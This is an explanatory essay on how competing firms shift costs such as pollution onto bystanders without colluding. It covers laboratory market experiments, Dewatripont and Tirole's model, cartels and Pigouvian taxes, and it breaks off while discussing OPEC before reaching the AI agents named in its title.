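# How competing firms shift costs onto third parties without colluding, and what this implies for AI agents

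## What does it mean for firms to shift costs onto third parties?

Firms shift costs onto third parties when people who had no say in what the firms do bear some of the cost and are not compensated. Economists call this an external cost, or a negative externality, and pollution is the usual example. In 1941, pollution from paper mills upstream on the Androscoggin River reached Lewiston, Maine. Wallace Scot McFarlane writes on Oxford University Press's blog that the stench made people crossing the bridge throw up, and that foam blew off the water into the streets. Parts of the river had almost no oxygen, and no fish.

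The mills had to pay for wood, wages and machinery, and the price of paper had to cover those expenses. They paid nothing for polluting the river. The people on the bridge bore that cost instead. They were third parties (or bystanders), meaning people whom a market or activity affects although they are not buyers, sellers or users in it. A Lewiston resident might also buy paper, but one who never did still smelled the river. A firm can shift a cost without planning to. A mill owner who wished the town well but never thought about the water would have shifted the same cost.

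### Private, external and social cost

The private cost of a product is what its producer pays to make it. The external cost falls on people who don't decide on the activity, without their consent and without payment to them. Social cost is the sum of the two, so it includes the producer's own costs, despite what the name may suggest.

*Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of CORE Econ's economics textbook, gives a numerical example set on an imaginary island, where banana growers use a pesticide that washes into the sea and kills fish. Bananas sell for $400 a ton on the world market. Each extra ton costs the growers a little more than the one before, so they expand until the last ton costs them $400, at 80,000 tons a year. That last ton also costs the island's fishermen $275 in lost catch, so its social cost is $675, although it is worth only $400 to its buyers.

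If the growers produced one ton less, the fishermen would gain $275 and the growers would lose almost nothing, because that ton sold for barely more than it cost to grow. With each further ton cut, the fishermen gain slightly less and the growers lose slightly more. The fishermen's gain exceeds the growers' loss until output falls to 38,000 tons, where the growers' cost of about $295 for the last ton and the fishermen's loss of about $105 from it add up to the price. Any further cut would cost the growers more than it saved the fishermen. Economists call this output Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one group better off without making another worse off. The fishermen still lose some of their catch at this output, and efficiency in this sense does not require anyone to compensate them.

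If one company owned both the plantations and the fishing boats, it would choose 38,000 tons without any prompting, since the dead fish would be its own loss. The pesticide would affect the water in the same way, but the cost would no longer be external, because a cost is external only when someone other than the decision-maker bears it. Pigou gives a more everyday example in *The Economics of Welfare*. A landowner keeps game, and rabbits from the estate overrun the neighbour's fields. The neighbour bears an uncompensated loss unless the neighbour is the landowner's tenant, in which case the rent will be lower to allow for the rabbits.

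Most of the losses that Pigou lists are less dramatic than the damage to the Androscoggin. Factory smoke in a large town meant that people had to wash clothes and clean rooms more often and use more artificial light. The expense was small for each household but added up to a large sum across the town. Some of the people who bear such costs have not been born yet. Dasgupta (2025), in *Human Institutions and Ecological Systems, 1*, defines externalities as the "unaccounted-for consequences for others, including future people" of what someone does, where "unaccounted-for" means that nobody engaged with those people beforehand.

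### One-way and mutual external costs

The mills on the Androscoggin polluted the river downstream at Lewiston, and the residents there did no such harm to the mills. This is a one-way external cost, a harm that those who act impose on people who take no part in the activity. An external cost can also be mutual, meaning that the users of a resource impose it on each other. On a shared fishing ground, for example, each boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the rest, so every skipper both causes the loss and suffers from it.

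The distinction matters because it affects who wants the harm to stop. Boat owners would all gain from a limit that applied to all of them, so they have their own reason to want one. Mill owners would gain nothing from a limit on waste, because they would pay for the treatment works and the town would get the clean river. Real cases often mix the two, since a mill that needs clean water is harmed by the mills upstream, just as the town is. Greenhouse gases are also a mixture. Dasgupta (2025), in *Human Institutions and Ecological Systems, 2*, counts the atmosphere, as a place to put waste gases, among the most prominent resources that anyone may use without limit. Countries that emit today harm one another, but they also harm people a century from now, who cannot harm them in return.

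Economists use "reciprocal" in two senses when they write about externalities. *The Environment as a Commodity* (Dasgupta, 1989) has separate sections on "unidirectional" and "reciprocal" externalities, and other economists also use "reciprocal" to mean that the parties harm each other. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), the most famous article on the subject, uses it to mean that preventing harm to one party harms the other. In Coase's example, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door. Stopping the noise would spare the doctor but hurt the confectioner, so the question is which loss is more serious. Every external cost is reciprocal in this sense, even when the harm itself runs only one way, as it did on the Androscoggin, where cleaner water for Lewiston would have cost the mills money.

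### Real harm and price changes

A firm can also hurt outsiders through market prices, without affecting their air, water or health. Economists call a loss or gain that reaches others only through a change in market prices a pecuniary effect. *Market Harms and Market Benefits* (Wilkinson, 2022) quotes an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a lacemaker has a cupboardful of lace ready for tomorrow's market. This afternoon, somebody invents a machine that makes lace cheaply. The lacemaker's stock is now worth less, though it is as good as it was this morning.

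Economists usually recommend correcting real harms and leaving pecuniary effects alone. If the price of lace falls from $10 to $8 a yard and the lacemaker sells 100 yards, the lacemaker loses $200 and the customers gain the same $200, so nothing is wasted. On the banana island, by contrast, the last ton cost the fishermen $275 and brought the growers almost nothing. The fishermen could have paid the growers to forgo it, and both sides would have been better off. No payment among the lacemaker, the inventor and the customers could make one of them better off without making another worse off.

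Pigou used this reasoning against people who wanted railways to compensate the canals they were putting out of business, and against towns that kept electric lighting out to protect their own gasworks. If a newcomer had to pay for every loss that lower prices caused its rivals, hardly anyone could afford to compete. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) call the rule "central to the effective operation of a market economy" in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, an article about where the rule fails.

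It assumes, among other things, that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade everything they would want to trade, including insurance against each thing that might go wrong. Real markets are incomplete. For instance, a business can insure the profits it would lose after a fire, but not against a fall in profits from any cause. Lee and Zeckhauser construct an example with two groups of producers who each make a different good. Everyone has to decide in advance how to divide their effort between two equally likely futures (a wet year and a dry one, say), and no insurance is available. Once they know which kind of year it is, they trade at competitive prices. When each person makes the best choice on their own, everyone has an expected utility (a numerical score for well-being, averaged over the two futures) of 1.2091. If they had all chosen somewhat riskier plans, everyone would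 have had 1.2106.

The gain is tiny, but everyone gets it, and no producer could have obtained it alone, because one producer's output does not move the price. Geanakoplos and colleagues explain where such gains come from in *Generic inefficiency of stock market equilibrium*. A change in prices moves income from one possible future to another, which partly replaces the missing insurance. With complete markets, that insurance is already available, so the same price change leaves welfare unchanged.

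It is less clear how much this should worry a government. Stiglitz and Greenwald find in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that taxes that would make some people better off and nobody worse off "almost always exist" under such conditions, and they suggest that observable indicators could help to identify them. But in a second example of Lee and Zeckhauser's, the improvement comes from safer plans instead of riskier ones, so a regulator who knew only that insurance was missing would not know which kind to encourage.

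Unequal wealth raises a different problem, because the lace calculation treats a dollar as worth the same to whoever holds it. In Bengal in 1943, hoarding, panic buying and speculation drove up the price of rice until many of the poorest could not buy enough to live on, and about three million people died. By Wilkinson's account, the province grew its largest rice crop to date that year. The sellers may have gained as much money as the buyers lost, but those gains did not make up for the deaths. A price rise can also favour the poor. When Western shoppers discovered quinoa, its price rose from $350 a tonne to a peak of $2,770, and the farmers who gained were among the poorest people in Peru and Bolivia. Wilkinson estimates that each extra $10 spent on quinoa costs its other consumers, who are typically better off, at least $13.90 and gives the growers the same amount.

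Wilkinson concludes that shoppers sometimes have a moral duty to buy or avoid a product because of how their choices affect its price. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, a reply in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, rejects this argument and holds that such effects "should be left alone". That is hard to accept in the case of the Bengal famine, though the famine is at least as much a case against letting people go without money for food as against buying rice. The dispute is about fairness, as neither the famine nor the quinoa boom shows that price changes waste resources the way poisoning a fishery does.

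### Collusion and parallel conduct

When every mill on a river dumps the same waste, an observer might naturally suspect collusion, which is coordination among rivals, by agreement or by tacit understanding, to limit competition between them. Paper mills would be colluding if their owners agreed to make less paper so that its price would rise. Each owner could then earn more by secretly making extra, so the agreement lasts only as long as each expects the others to notice and retaliate. Rivals can also limit competition without communicating. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may both keep their prices high because each has learned that the other will match a price cut within the hour.

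In parallel conduct, firms do the same thing without coordinating because they face the same incentives, just as people on a street put up umbrellas when it rains. Treating waste costs each mill money and earns it nothing, whatever the other mills do. One way to tell parallel conduct from collusion is to ask what a firm would do if it were certain that its rivals would never react. A petrol station that had kept its price high in step with its rivals would cut it, while a mill would go on dumping because treating its waste would still earn it nothing.

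Game theorists call the mills' situation a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, meaning a set of choices in which no one gains by changing only their own choice. A mill that installed treatment works while the others carried on dumping would have higher costs and no more revenue, so it doesn't install them. A Nash equilibrium can leave everyone in it worse off than they need to be. A fishing fleet can be in one with every boat out every day, although every owner would be better off if the whole fleet stayed in port on Sundays. The term also doesn't by itself separate parallel conduct from collusion, since the two petrol stations may be in Nash equilibrium too, once each takes into account the price war that a cut would start. Their high prices depend on how each expects the other to respond, whereas the mills' dumping does not.

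CORE Econ's *Air pollution* uses the term "social dilemma" for cases where people acting independently get a worse outcome than they could have had by acting together. In the fishing fleet, the boat owners could get the better outcome by cooperating with each other, but on the river the town has to be included, because the mills have nothing to gain from agreeing among themselves to dump less.

### Where the ideas came from

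Alfred Marshall, a Cambridge economist, supplied the word "external". His *Principles of Economics* (1890) described "external economies", the savings a firm enjoys because the industry around it has grown rather than through its own actions. Arthur Pigou, his successor at Cambridge, applied the idea to harms as well as benefits. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he compared what an investment returns to the investor with what it returns to society, and proposed taxes and subsidies where the two differ. Pigou reports that Marshall had earlier suggested, to a witness before a royal commission, that anyone who built a house in an already crowded district should have to contribute to free playgrounds.

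In 1954 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon modeled how users of a resource harm each other, using the example of a fishery under open access, where no one can be kept from using the resource. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin described much the same problem among herders on a common pasture and gave it the name most people know, "the tragedy of the commons". Coase had criticized the tradition Pigou founded in a 1960 article. He argued that making the polluter pay often leads to undesirable results, and that the two sides could settle the matter between themselves if bargaining cost nothing.

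## Why do competing firms harm bystanders when none of them agreed to?

Competing firms harm bystanders because the harmful way of making a product is often the cheapest, and buyers who do not suffer the harm tend to buy from whoever charges least. Each firm can choose the harmful method without agreeing to anything with the others. The economists Björn Bartling and Roberto Weber designed a small market where each of these steps is visible, and paid people to trade in it to see whether they would behave as badly as the theory predicts.

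### A market for clean and dirty products

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013), six firms compete for five buyers. Each firm chooses to make a clean or dirty product, sets a price, and can sell at most one unit. Both versions are worth 50 points to a buyer. The clean version costs 10 points to make and the dirty one costs nothing, but each dirty sale takes 60 points from a bystander.

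| | Dirty sale at price *p* | Clean sale at price *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 50 − *p* | 50 − *p* |
| Firm | *p* | *p* − 10 |
| Bystander | −60 | 0 |
| All three together | −10 | 40 |

The price only moves points from the buyer to the firm, so it doesn't change the three people's combined total. A dirty sale lowers that total by 10 points, and a clean sale raises it by 40.

Suppose all six firms charge 30 and buyers care only about their own gain. A firm earns 30 from a dirty sale but only 20 from a clean one, whatever the other firms produce. With five buyers and six firms, one firm has no customer. It can win one by charging 29, and the firm it displaces can then charge 28. The price keeps falling as long as a firm without a customer can profit by undercutting the others. At a price of 10, a clean firm only breaks even but a dirty firm still profits, so a dirty firm can undercut a clean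 one at any price that covers the clean firm's costs. Theory predicts that the price will fall to zero and that every product sold will be dirty.

At that price the firms earn nothing from the harm they do. The buyers get the whole benefit, gaining 50 points each. If firms could make only the clean product, the price would have stopped falling at 10, and each buyer would have gained 40. So each bystander loses 60 points to save a buyer 10, and the firms make no profit in either case. When competition is weaker, the firms keep some of the saving.

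### "If I don't, a rival will"

A firm owner who feels bad about harming bystanders can use the excuse that a rival would make the sale anyway. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, call this the "replacement logic". They find it among arms exporters, doctors who overprescribe opioids, and farmers who say that if domestic farms stopped using cages, shops would import cheaper meat from crueller farms. The economist Armin Falk calls it "a general characteristic of markets" in *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release.

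Whether the excuse is true depends on what the rivals would do. Bystanders lose 300 points in total from five dirty sales. If one firm refuses to sell, the one firm without a customer makes the sale instead, and the bystanders still lose 300. If two firms refuse, only four remain to serve five buyers, so one bystander is spared and the total loss falls to 240.

The excuse that "a rival will" do it anyway is also false when a firm can produce cleanly and still keep its customer. If the going price is 30, a firm can switch to clean production, which costs 10 points, and still earn 20 without raising its price. It keeps the sale, and a bystander keeps 60 points. An owner who uses the excuse at that price is really avoiding the 10-point cost. Once competition has pushed the price below 10, the excuse is true, because a clean firm could keep the customer only by selling at a loss.

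On CORE Econ's banana island, a grower would be wrong to claim that its competitors would do the same harm if it cut back, even though it has many of them. One grower's cut would not change the world price, so the others on the island would have no reason to produce more, and the fishermen would catch more fish.

Even when the excuse is true for each firm, it isn't true for all of them together. Any one of the five sellers could say that its sale made no difference, yet the five sales together caused the entire loss. The excuse also matters only to people who judge an act by its results. Someone who thinks it is wrong to sell weapons to a dictator will still think so when another dealer is ready to sell them.

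People do act on this excuse, though. Dewatripont and Tirole describe an experiment by Falk and colleagues (2020) in which a participant could give up €10 to save a mouse's life. In another version, eight participants each had the same choice, and the mouse survived only if all eight gave up the money. Many more people kept the money when they were in a group. This is an extreme case, because a single refusal made everyone else's sacrifice useless. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), whom Dewatripont and Tirole cite, found the excuse less common where a strong social norm applied.

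### How competition spreads cost-cutting

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that explanations of unethical conduct dwell on greed and neglect competition. In one of his examples, a clothing maker that hires children pays lower wages and can charge less, so its rivals have to find a similar saving or lose customers. An importer that bribes a customs official to lower a tariff gains the same kind of advantage. *Social Responsibility in Market Interaction* (Irlenbusch and Saxler, 2015) summarises the argument as being that only the firm with the lowest costs has a good chance of staying in the market. One unscrupulous firm is enough to start the process, and an owner with scruples may end up copying the others or closing down.

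Shleifer also argues that when unethical conduct cuts costs, competition forces firms to pass the saving on to customers, which leaves the owners poorer. People with less money spend less on most things they value, and he expects owners to spend less on behaving ethically too. By the same reasoning, he is more hopeful about the long run, because competition promotes growth, and richer people can better afford to behave well.

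The hopeful part of Shleifer's argument has some experimental support. In *Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?*, Bartling, Valero and Weber raised buyers' incomes partway through a laboratory market in which less harmful products cost more to make. The buyers then chose less harmful products, but the effect was very modest unless the rise was large, comparable to the growth of China's income per person between 2006 and 2017. Firms also took part of what the richer buyers were willing to pay as a higher markup, which did not help the bystanders. However, the experiment studied buyers, while Shleifer's short-run worry is about owners.

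### What people do in laboratory markets

In an early experiment by the economist Charles Plott (1983), purchases harmed other participants. By Bartling and Weber's account, the market still moved towards the outcome that theory predicts for self-interested traders. The people harmed were also traders in that market. Later experiments have mostly looked at harm to outsiders who can neither buy nor sell, and who might arouse more sympathy.

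In the best-known of them, reported in *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money in return for a mouse's death. The mice were surplus laboratory animals due to die anyway, and the researchers bought and looked after the ones that participants spared. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46 percent of the 124 people who decided alone would accept the death for €10 or less. In a second group, a buyer and a seller bargained over €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. In that group, 72 percent of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 percent did.

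That comparison varied both bargaining and repetition. The people who decided alone did so once, while the pairs of traders played ten rounds, and Falk and Szech used the lowest price each seller would take in any round. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two. Participants in Zurich could take a share of 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not give a charity 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation. Some people decided alone and others bargained in pairs, and in each case some did so once and others ten times. The original difference reappeared, but the researchers traced it to repetition rather than bargaining. This undermines the claim that markets corrupt people. But real firms choose between clean and dirty production again and again, so restraint that wears off with repetition does little to protect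 bystanders.

Falk and Szech had also seen prices fall in their larger market and took this as a further sign of moral decay. *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2016) tested this interpretation by comparing markets that were identical except for whether trading harmed outsiders. In the harmful version, each trade cancelled a donation of €21.40 to UNICEF, enough for 100 doses of measles vaccine. Prices fell in both versions when sellers outnumbered buyers, as they had in the mouse market, though slightly more slowly in later rounds of the harmful version. When buyers outnumbered sellers, prices rose in both. The harm did reduce how often people traded. With five buyers and five sellers, they completed 98 percent of possible trades in the harmless version and 67 percent in the harmful one.

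In the same experiment, restraint prevented less harm when someone else was waiting to trade. With six buyers and four sellers, harm reduced trading only from almost 100 percent to 93 percent. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether a refusal prevents a trade. In a market with five people on each side, anyone who refuses prevents one trade in five. When six buyers compete for four sellers, a buyer who refuses prevents none, because another buyer steps in. Participants in the two markets may have been equally reluctant to cause harm, but their reluctance saved fewer donations in the market with more buyers than sellers.

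In the mouse and vaccine markets, the only way to avoid harm was not to trade. Bartling and Weber's participants could also trade clean products, which harmed no one. Over 24 rounds, 44 percent of the products they bought were clean, where theory had predicted none. The share was 50 percent in the first three rounds and then stayed between 42 and 46 percent. When the researchers raised the number of firms from six to eight, the clean share was 54 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. They also had other people make the buyers' choices, with the same payoffs but without the language of prices and products. Those people chose the harmless option 54 percent of the time, so the market seems to have increased the harm to bystanders, but not by very much.

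This was much better than predicted, but the average bystander still lost about 34 points a round. With 44 percent of sales clean, the three people together gained about 12 points from the average sale. They would have lost 10 points per sale if every sale had been dirty and gained 40 if every sale had been clean.

Competition in the laboratory was also milder than in the theory. Bartling and Weber's price estimates imply that by the last round a dirty product sold for about 20 points and a clean one for about 25. A clean seller therefore made about 15 points and a dirty one about 20, so selling the clean product reduced a firm's profit but didn't threaten its survival. With eight firms, prices fell further, to about 10 for the dirty product and 18 for the clean one, but the typical clean seller still made about 8.

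The buyers' choices suggest that the average buyer would not have covered the full cost of clean production if the price of the dirty product had fallen to zero. On average, buyers gave one point of their own about the same weight as 11 of the bystander's, so they would pay a little over 5 points to prevent a loss of 60. That is about half of the 10 points that clean production costs, and in the experiment the sellers paid the other half out of their profits. With the dirty product at zero, a clean firm would have had to charge all 10 points just to break even. Some buyers would have paid that, since people differed a lot. In the second half of the experiment, 29 percent of buyers chose the clean product every time they had a choice and 23 percent never did.

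Real pollution is often spread thinly, as in Pigou's example of factory smoke that gave each household a little extra washing. People might care less about a loss of 60 points if it were shared by a crowd. *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets* (Valero, Weber and Bartling, 2019) compared harm to one person with harm divided among many, and found that traders behaved only slightly differently. The study again found substantial restraint, and FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists it as a successful replication. This is the only replication the entry lists, and two of the study's three authors had worked on the original.

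Restraint also depends on who is trading. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), the published version of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, adds a comparison between Switzerland and China. Outside the market, participants in the two countries showed similar concern for others, but dirty production was significantly more common in the Chinese markets, so there is no reason to expect the Swiss figure of 44 percent to hold everywhere.

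Irlenbusch and Saxler tested which features of a market weaken restraint. Pairs of participants could each earn up to €30 by accepting that a child in another city would go without a warm school meal. When a deal needed both people's consent, so that they shared the responsibility, they tended to behave more selfishly than when one person decided alone. Describing the choice as buying and selling made this effect much stronger. Seeing what the other person had chosen made people less selfish, and a good number refused even large gains. This last result is encouraging, but it depends on there being some good behaviour to see. A mill owner who sees every other mill on the river dumping waste would instead learn that dumping is normal.

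### Competition among emissions inspectors

Students in a laboratory don't face the pressures of running a business, so evidence from real firms is also useful. Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied service stations that inspect vehicles' exhaust emissions. The driver pays for the inspection and wants to pass, and the station wants the driver to come back. If the station passes a car that should fail, both get what they want, but the exhaust harms the people who breathe it. According to a summary quoted in The Dish's *Competition And Corruption* (2012), misconduct "appears to increase with the threat of losing customers to rivals".

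Stations with many rivals may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the age of the cars they inspect, so this field evidence cannot isolate competition as well as an experiment can. Still, it suggests that competition harms bystanders, whereas adding firms to the laboratory market did not. One difference is that the laboratory buyers gained the same 50 points from either product, and some preferred the clean one. A driver with a smoky car, by contrast, wants a lenient inspector and may leave a strict one for a nearby station.

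### When more competition changes a firm's ethics

Dewatripont and Tirole's theory can account for both results. It assumes that owners want profit but also care somewhat about the harm they do. Suppose an owner values sparing a bystander one point of loss α times as much as earning one point of profit. In the clean-or-dirty market, clean production costs 10 points more per unit and spares a bystander a loss of 60. If the owner switches to clean production and keeps the price the same, buyers who don't care about the difference will keep buying as before. The owner loses 10 points on each sale and gains something worth 60α, so the switch is worthwhile if α is more than one-sixth, regardless of the number of rivals.

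The general version allows for buyers who do care, and for many degrees of good conduct instead of two. The owner chooses a level of conduct, *a*, at which

α*W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + φ′(*a*).

The left side is the value, per unit sold, that the owner puts on the good that slightly better conduct does for others. On the right, *c*′ is the extra cost of producing each unit that way, and φ′ is the discount buyers would need to accept the better conduct. φ′ is positive for a lenient inspector, whose customers would want a discount for strictness, and negative when buyers will pay extra for clean products. The equation does not depend on how many firms there are or how easily customers move between them.

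Fierce competition makes it easier for a firm to lose customers by behaving well, but it also makes each customer worth less, because it has already reduced the profit on each sale. These effects cancel exactly, leaving the incentive to behave well unchanged, if firms can adjust their prices, the cost of good conduct rises in step with output, and owners care about harm in proportion to how much they sell. Dewatripont and Tirole regard the experiment with clean and dirty products as consistent with their result.

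Shleifer reaches a different conclusion partly because he assumes something different about owners. Dewatripont and Tirole's model keeps α the same however little the owner earns, whereas Shleifer argues that poorer owners care less about ethics, or at least will pay less for them. In effect, α falls as competition reduces their incomes. Settling the point would require evidence about owners under financial pressure, which the experiment that varied buyers' incomes does not provide.

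If the authorities set the fee for an emissions test, a strict station can't offer drivers a discount to offset the greater risk of failing. Leniency is then one of the few ways left to attract them, and each additional rival makes it more tempting. The same could happen wherever a regulator sets the price and the customer wants something harmful, such as an unnecessary prescription or a false sick note. If customers prefer good conduct, a fixed price has the opposite effect, because firms that can't compete on price compete by behaving better.

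### Entry, investors and uninformed buyers

The cancellation also fails if good conduct would require a firm to sell at a loss. An owner with an α of one-half would like to make the clean product, which costs 10 points to make, but cannot for long match a rival who cares nothing for bystanders and sells the dirty one for 3. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when buyers prefer the less ethical version and competition becomes very intense, every firm's conduct approaches that of its least ethical profit-seeking rival. They call this a "race to the supplier ethical bottom". A single profit-seeking entrant can start it in a market that previously had only non-profits. In the clean-or-dirty market, the extra cost of clean production puts scrupulous firms under the same pressure even if buyers are indifferent.

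Bartling and Weber's experiment protected clean firms from being driven out by dirty ones. No new firms could enter the market. No firm could go bankrupt, because everyone started each round with a new 100 points. A dirty firm could sell only one unit, so it could not expand and take the clean firms' customers. In many real markets a firm can grow, and one unscrupulous firm with enough capacity could supply everyone. The experiment also assigned participants to the role of firm at random, whereas people outside the laboratory choose which business to go into. Those who mind a particular harm most may never enter an industry that causes it.

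Competition erodes restraint less easily when it comes from buyers. In the experiment on buyers' incomes, richer buyers chose less harmful products even though each firm could serve the entire market. A dirty entrant can win customers from a clean firm by charging less, unless those customers are willing to pay the full extra cost of the clean version. A clean firm with enough such customers can survive any amount of entry, but not if it has been covering part of that cost from its own profits.

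Investors can change a firm's conduct without changing anybody's values. Suppose a manager receives a fifth of the firm's profit as a bonus. Making a clean unit then costs the manager only 2 of the 10 points, so an α of one-thirtieth is enough to make it worthwhile. If new owners raise the manager's share to half, the cost rises to 5 points and the required α to one-twelfth. Managers with an α between these two values will switch from clean to dirty production, although they care about bystanders as much as before.

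Dewatripont and Tirole connect this to private equity firms, which buy businesses and usually give their managers strong incentives to raise profits. They cite a study of American nursing homes by Gupta and colleagues (2021), which found that private equity ownership increased the short-term death rate of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, by 10 percent. The researchers estimated that this amounted to 20,150 lives lost over twelve years. Those patients were the homes' own customers, and bystanders would have had even less protection from the same incentives. Investors can also encourage good behaviour. Some accept a lower return from a firm that behaves well, which reduces its costs, and in Dewatripont and Tirole's model even intense competition does not remove that advantage.

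Buyers can reward a clean firm only if they know it is clean. In another version of their market, Bartling and Weber hid this information unless buyers clicked a button. When clicking was free, buyers did it 73 percent of the time, and when it cost one point they did it 42 percent of the time. Those who didn't look almost always ended up with a dirty product. The clean share was still about 40 percent in both cases, which suggests that most people who cared were willing to check. But the information was always accurate and covered every product on offer. A real shirt buyer would have to investigate a chain of factories and then decide whether to believe what the company says about them.

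*Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026) considers buyers who know only how an industry behaves on average. Suppose they would pay 5 points more for a product they knew was clean. If they can see what each firm does, a clean firm can charge the full 5 points more. If they see only the average of ten firms, one firm that cleans up improves the industry's reputation by a tenth of what it would gain if all ten did. That firm can charge only half a point more, and so can each of its nine dirty rivals. With a hundred firms, the reward shrinks to a twentieth of a point. So when buyers care but can't tell the firms apart, more competitors mean worse conduct, even though Dewatripont and Tirole's other assumptions still hold.

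The result reverses when buyers want the harmful version. A driver learns something about how strict a station is as soon as the car passes or fails, so a station can attract drivers by being lenient, which harms people who breathe the exhaust. If drivers knew only how lenient stations were on average, a station would gain little by being more lenient than the rest, and even less if it had more rivals.

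## Would bystanders be better off if the firms colluded?

Bystanders are often better off when firms collude to raise prices. Firms that collude by agreement usually raise prices by producing less, and if every unit does some harm, producing fewer units reduces the harm. But firms can also agree not to make their products cleaner, and then bystanders lose whatever protection competition for customers would have given them.

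### A market in which every unit does harm

Suppose the price of a product is 100 minus the total number of units the firms make. Each unit costs its maker 20 and does 30 of harm to bystanders, so its social cost is 50. The fiftieth unit is worth 50 to its buyer and each later one is worth less, so the best output is 50 units.

Each firm decides how much to make, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Economists call this Cournot competition, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. One more unit earns a firm the price minus the 20 it costs to make. It also lowers the price by 1, and the firm loses that 1 on everything else it sells. A firm that makes *q* units out of a total of *Q* therefore gains by expanding until 80 − *Q* = *q*. In the Nash equilibrium this holds for every firm, and each of *n* identical firms makes *Q*/*n*. So

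80 − *Q* = *Q*/*n*, which gives *Q* = 80*n*/(*n* + 1).

A monopolist makes 40 units, and so does a cartel of any size if it includes every firm and acts as one. Output rises with the number of competing firms and approaches 80, where the price equals the private cost.

| | Output | Price | Buyers' gain | Firms' profit | Bystanders' loss | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly or cartel | 40 | 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
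| Best output | 50 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Two firms | 53.3 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 1,600 | 1,244 |
| Ten firms | 72.7 | 27.3 | 2,645 | 529 | 2,182 | 992 |
| Full competition | 80 | 20 | 3,200 | 0 | 2,400 | 800 |

Total welfare is what buyers and firms gain minus what bystanders lose. It equals 1,250 − (*Q* − 50)²/2, so it is highest when output is 50 and depends only on how far output is from that level. A cartel makes 10 units too few, and full competition makes 30 too many. If ten competing firms formed a cartel, welfare would rise from 992 to 1,200. If two did, it would fall from 1,244 to 1,200, because two competing firms already produce close to 50 units.

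Bystanders lose half as much under a cartel as under full competition, which is a gain of 1,200. The firms gain 1,600, but buyers lose 2,400. Under full competition, a tax of 30 a unit would cut output to 50 and raise 1,500. That revenue would be enough to compensate the bystanders for all the remaining harm, whereas a cartel's extra money goes to the firms' owners.

### Why a cartel's protection is accidental

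The cartel makes 40 units because that is the most profitable output, and it ignores the harm to bystanders. If each unit did 70 of harm instead of 30, the best output for society would be 10, but the cartel would still make 40. If each unit did only 10 of harm, the best output would be 70, and welfare would be 2,000 under the cartel, compared with 2,400 under full competition. In this market, a cartel produces higher welfare than full competition only if the harm is more than 20 a unit.

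A cartel also has no reason to make its product cleaner unless customers or the law reward it. Suppose a filter costing 1 a unit would prevent all the harm. Fitting it would save bystanders 1,200, but the cartel won't do it because its profit would fall from 1,600 to about 1,560.

A company that owned both the plantations and the fishing boats on CORE Econ's banana island would itself suffer the harm the plantations cause, whereas a cartel would include only the plantations. Coordination does give firms a reason to limit the harm they do to each other, as when several companies drain the same oil field and agree to operate it jointly.

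### How market structure changes the right tax

A Pigouvian tax is a charge per unit equal to the marginal damage, which here is 30. Under full competition it works as intended, raising each firm's cost per unit from 20 to 50 and reducing output to 50. A monopolist facing the same tax cuts its output from 40 to 25. The harm falls to 750, but buyers go without units that were worth more to them than the full social cost, and total welfare falls from 1,200 to 937.5. The economist James Buchanan warned in 1969 that taxing a monopolist this way can reduce welfare, because it already produces too little from its customers' point of view and the tax makes it produce even less.

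To find the right tax *t* for *n* firms, add it to each firm's cost, so that the equilibrium condition becomes 80 − *t* − *Q* = *Q*/*n*. Setting *Q* to 50 gives

*t* = 30 − 50/*n*.

The 50/*n* is the amount by which firms already hold back out of self-interest. At an output of 50, each firm sells 50/*n* units and would lose 1 on each if it made another, so it acts as though it were already paying a tax of that size. The regulator has to add only the difference between that and the harm per unit. The right tax is 25 with ten firms and 5 with two. With a monopolist it is −20, so the regulator would have to pay a polluter 20 a unit to pollute more. This would raise total welfare by 50, but bystanders would lose another 300 unless somebody compensated them.

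Charging the full 30 would reduce welfare in a market with three or fewer firms and raise it in a market with four or more. With ten firms, welfare would rise from 992 to about 1,240, almost the maximum, so the mistake matters mainly in concentrated industries. *Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination* (2025) credits Barnett (1980) with the general rule for a monopolist, which balances the reduction in harm against the loss from producing too little. If firms have different costs, the right tax can be higher than the damage, because it moves production from less efficient firms to more efficient ones.

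This seems to matter in the cement industry. Fowlie and colleagues (2016) studied ways of giving American cement makers tradable permits, which are transferable rights to emit up to a fixed total. They found that methods that did not account for the makers' market power could leave society worse off than no regulation.

### Evidence from oil and electricity

The largest test of Buchanan's point concerns a cartel of governments, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) uses the costs and capacities of almost every oil field in the world to compare actual oil production with what a perfectly competitive market would have produced. It estimates that market power prevented 67.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1970 and 2021, or about 1.7 years of global emissions according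 to NBER's *The Environmental Benefits of OPEC's Collusive Behavior* (2025).

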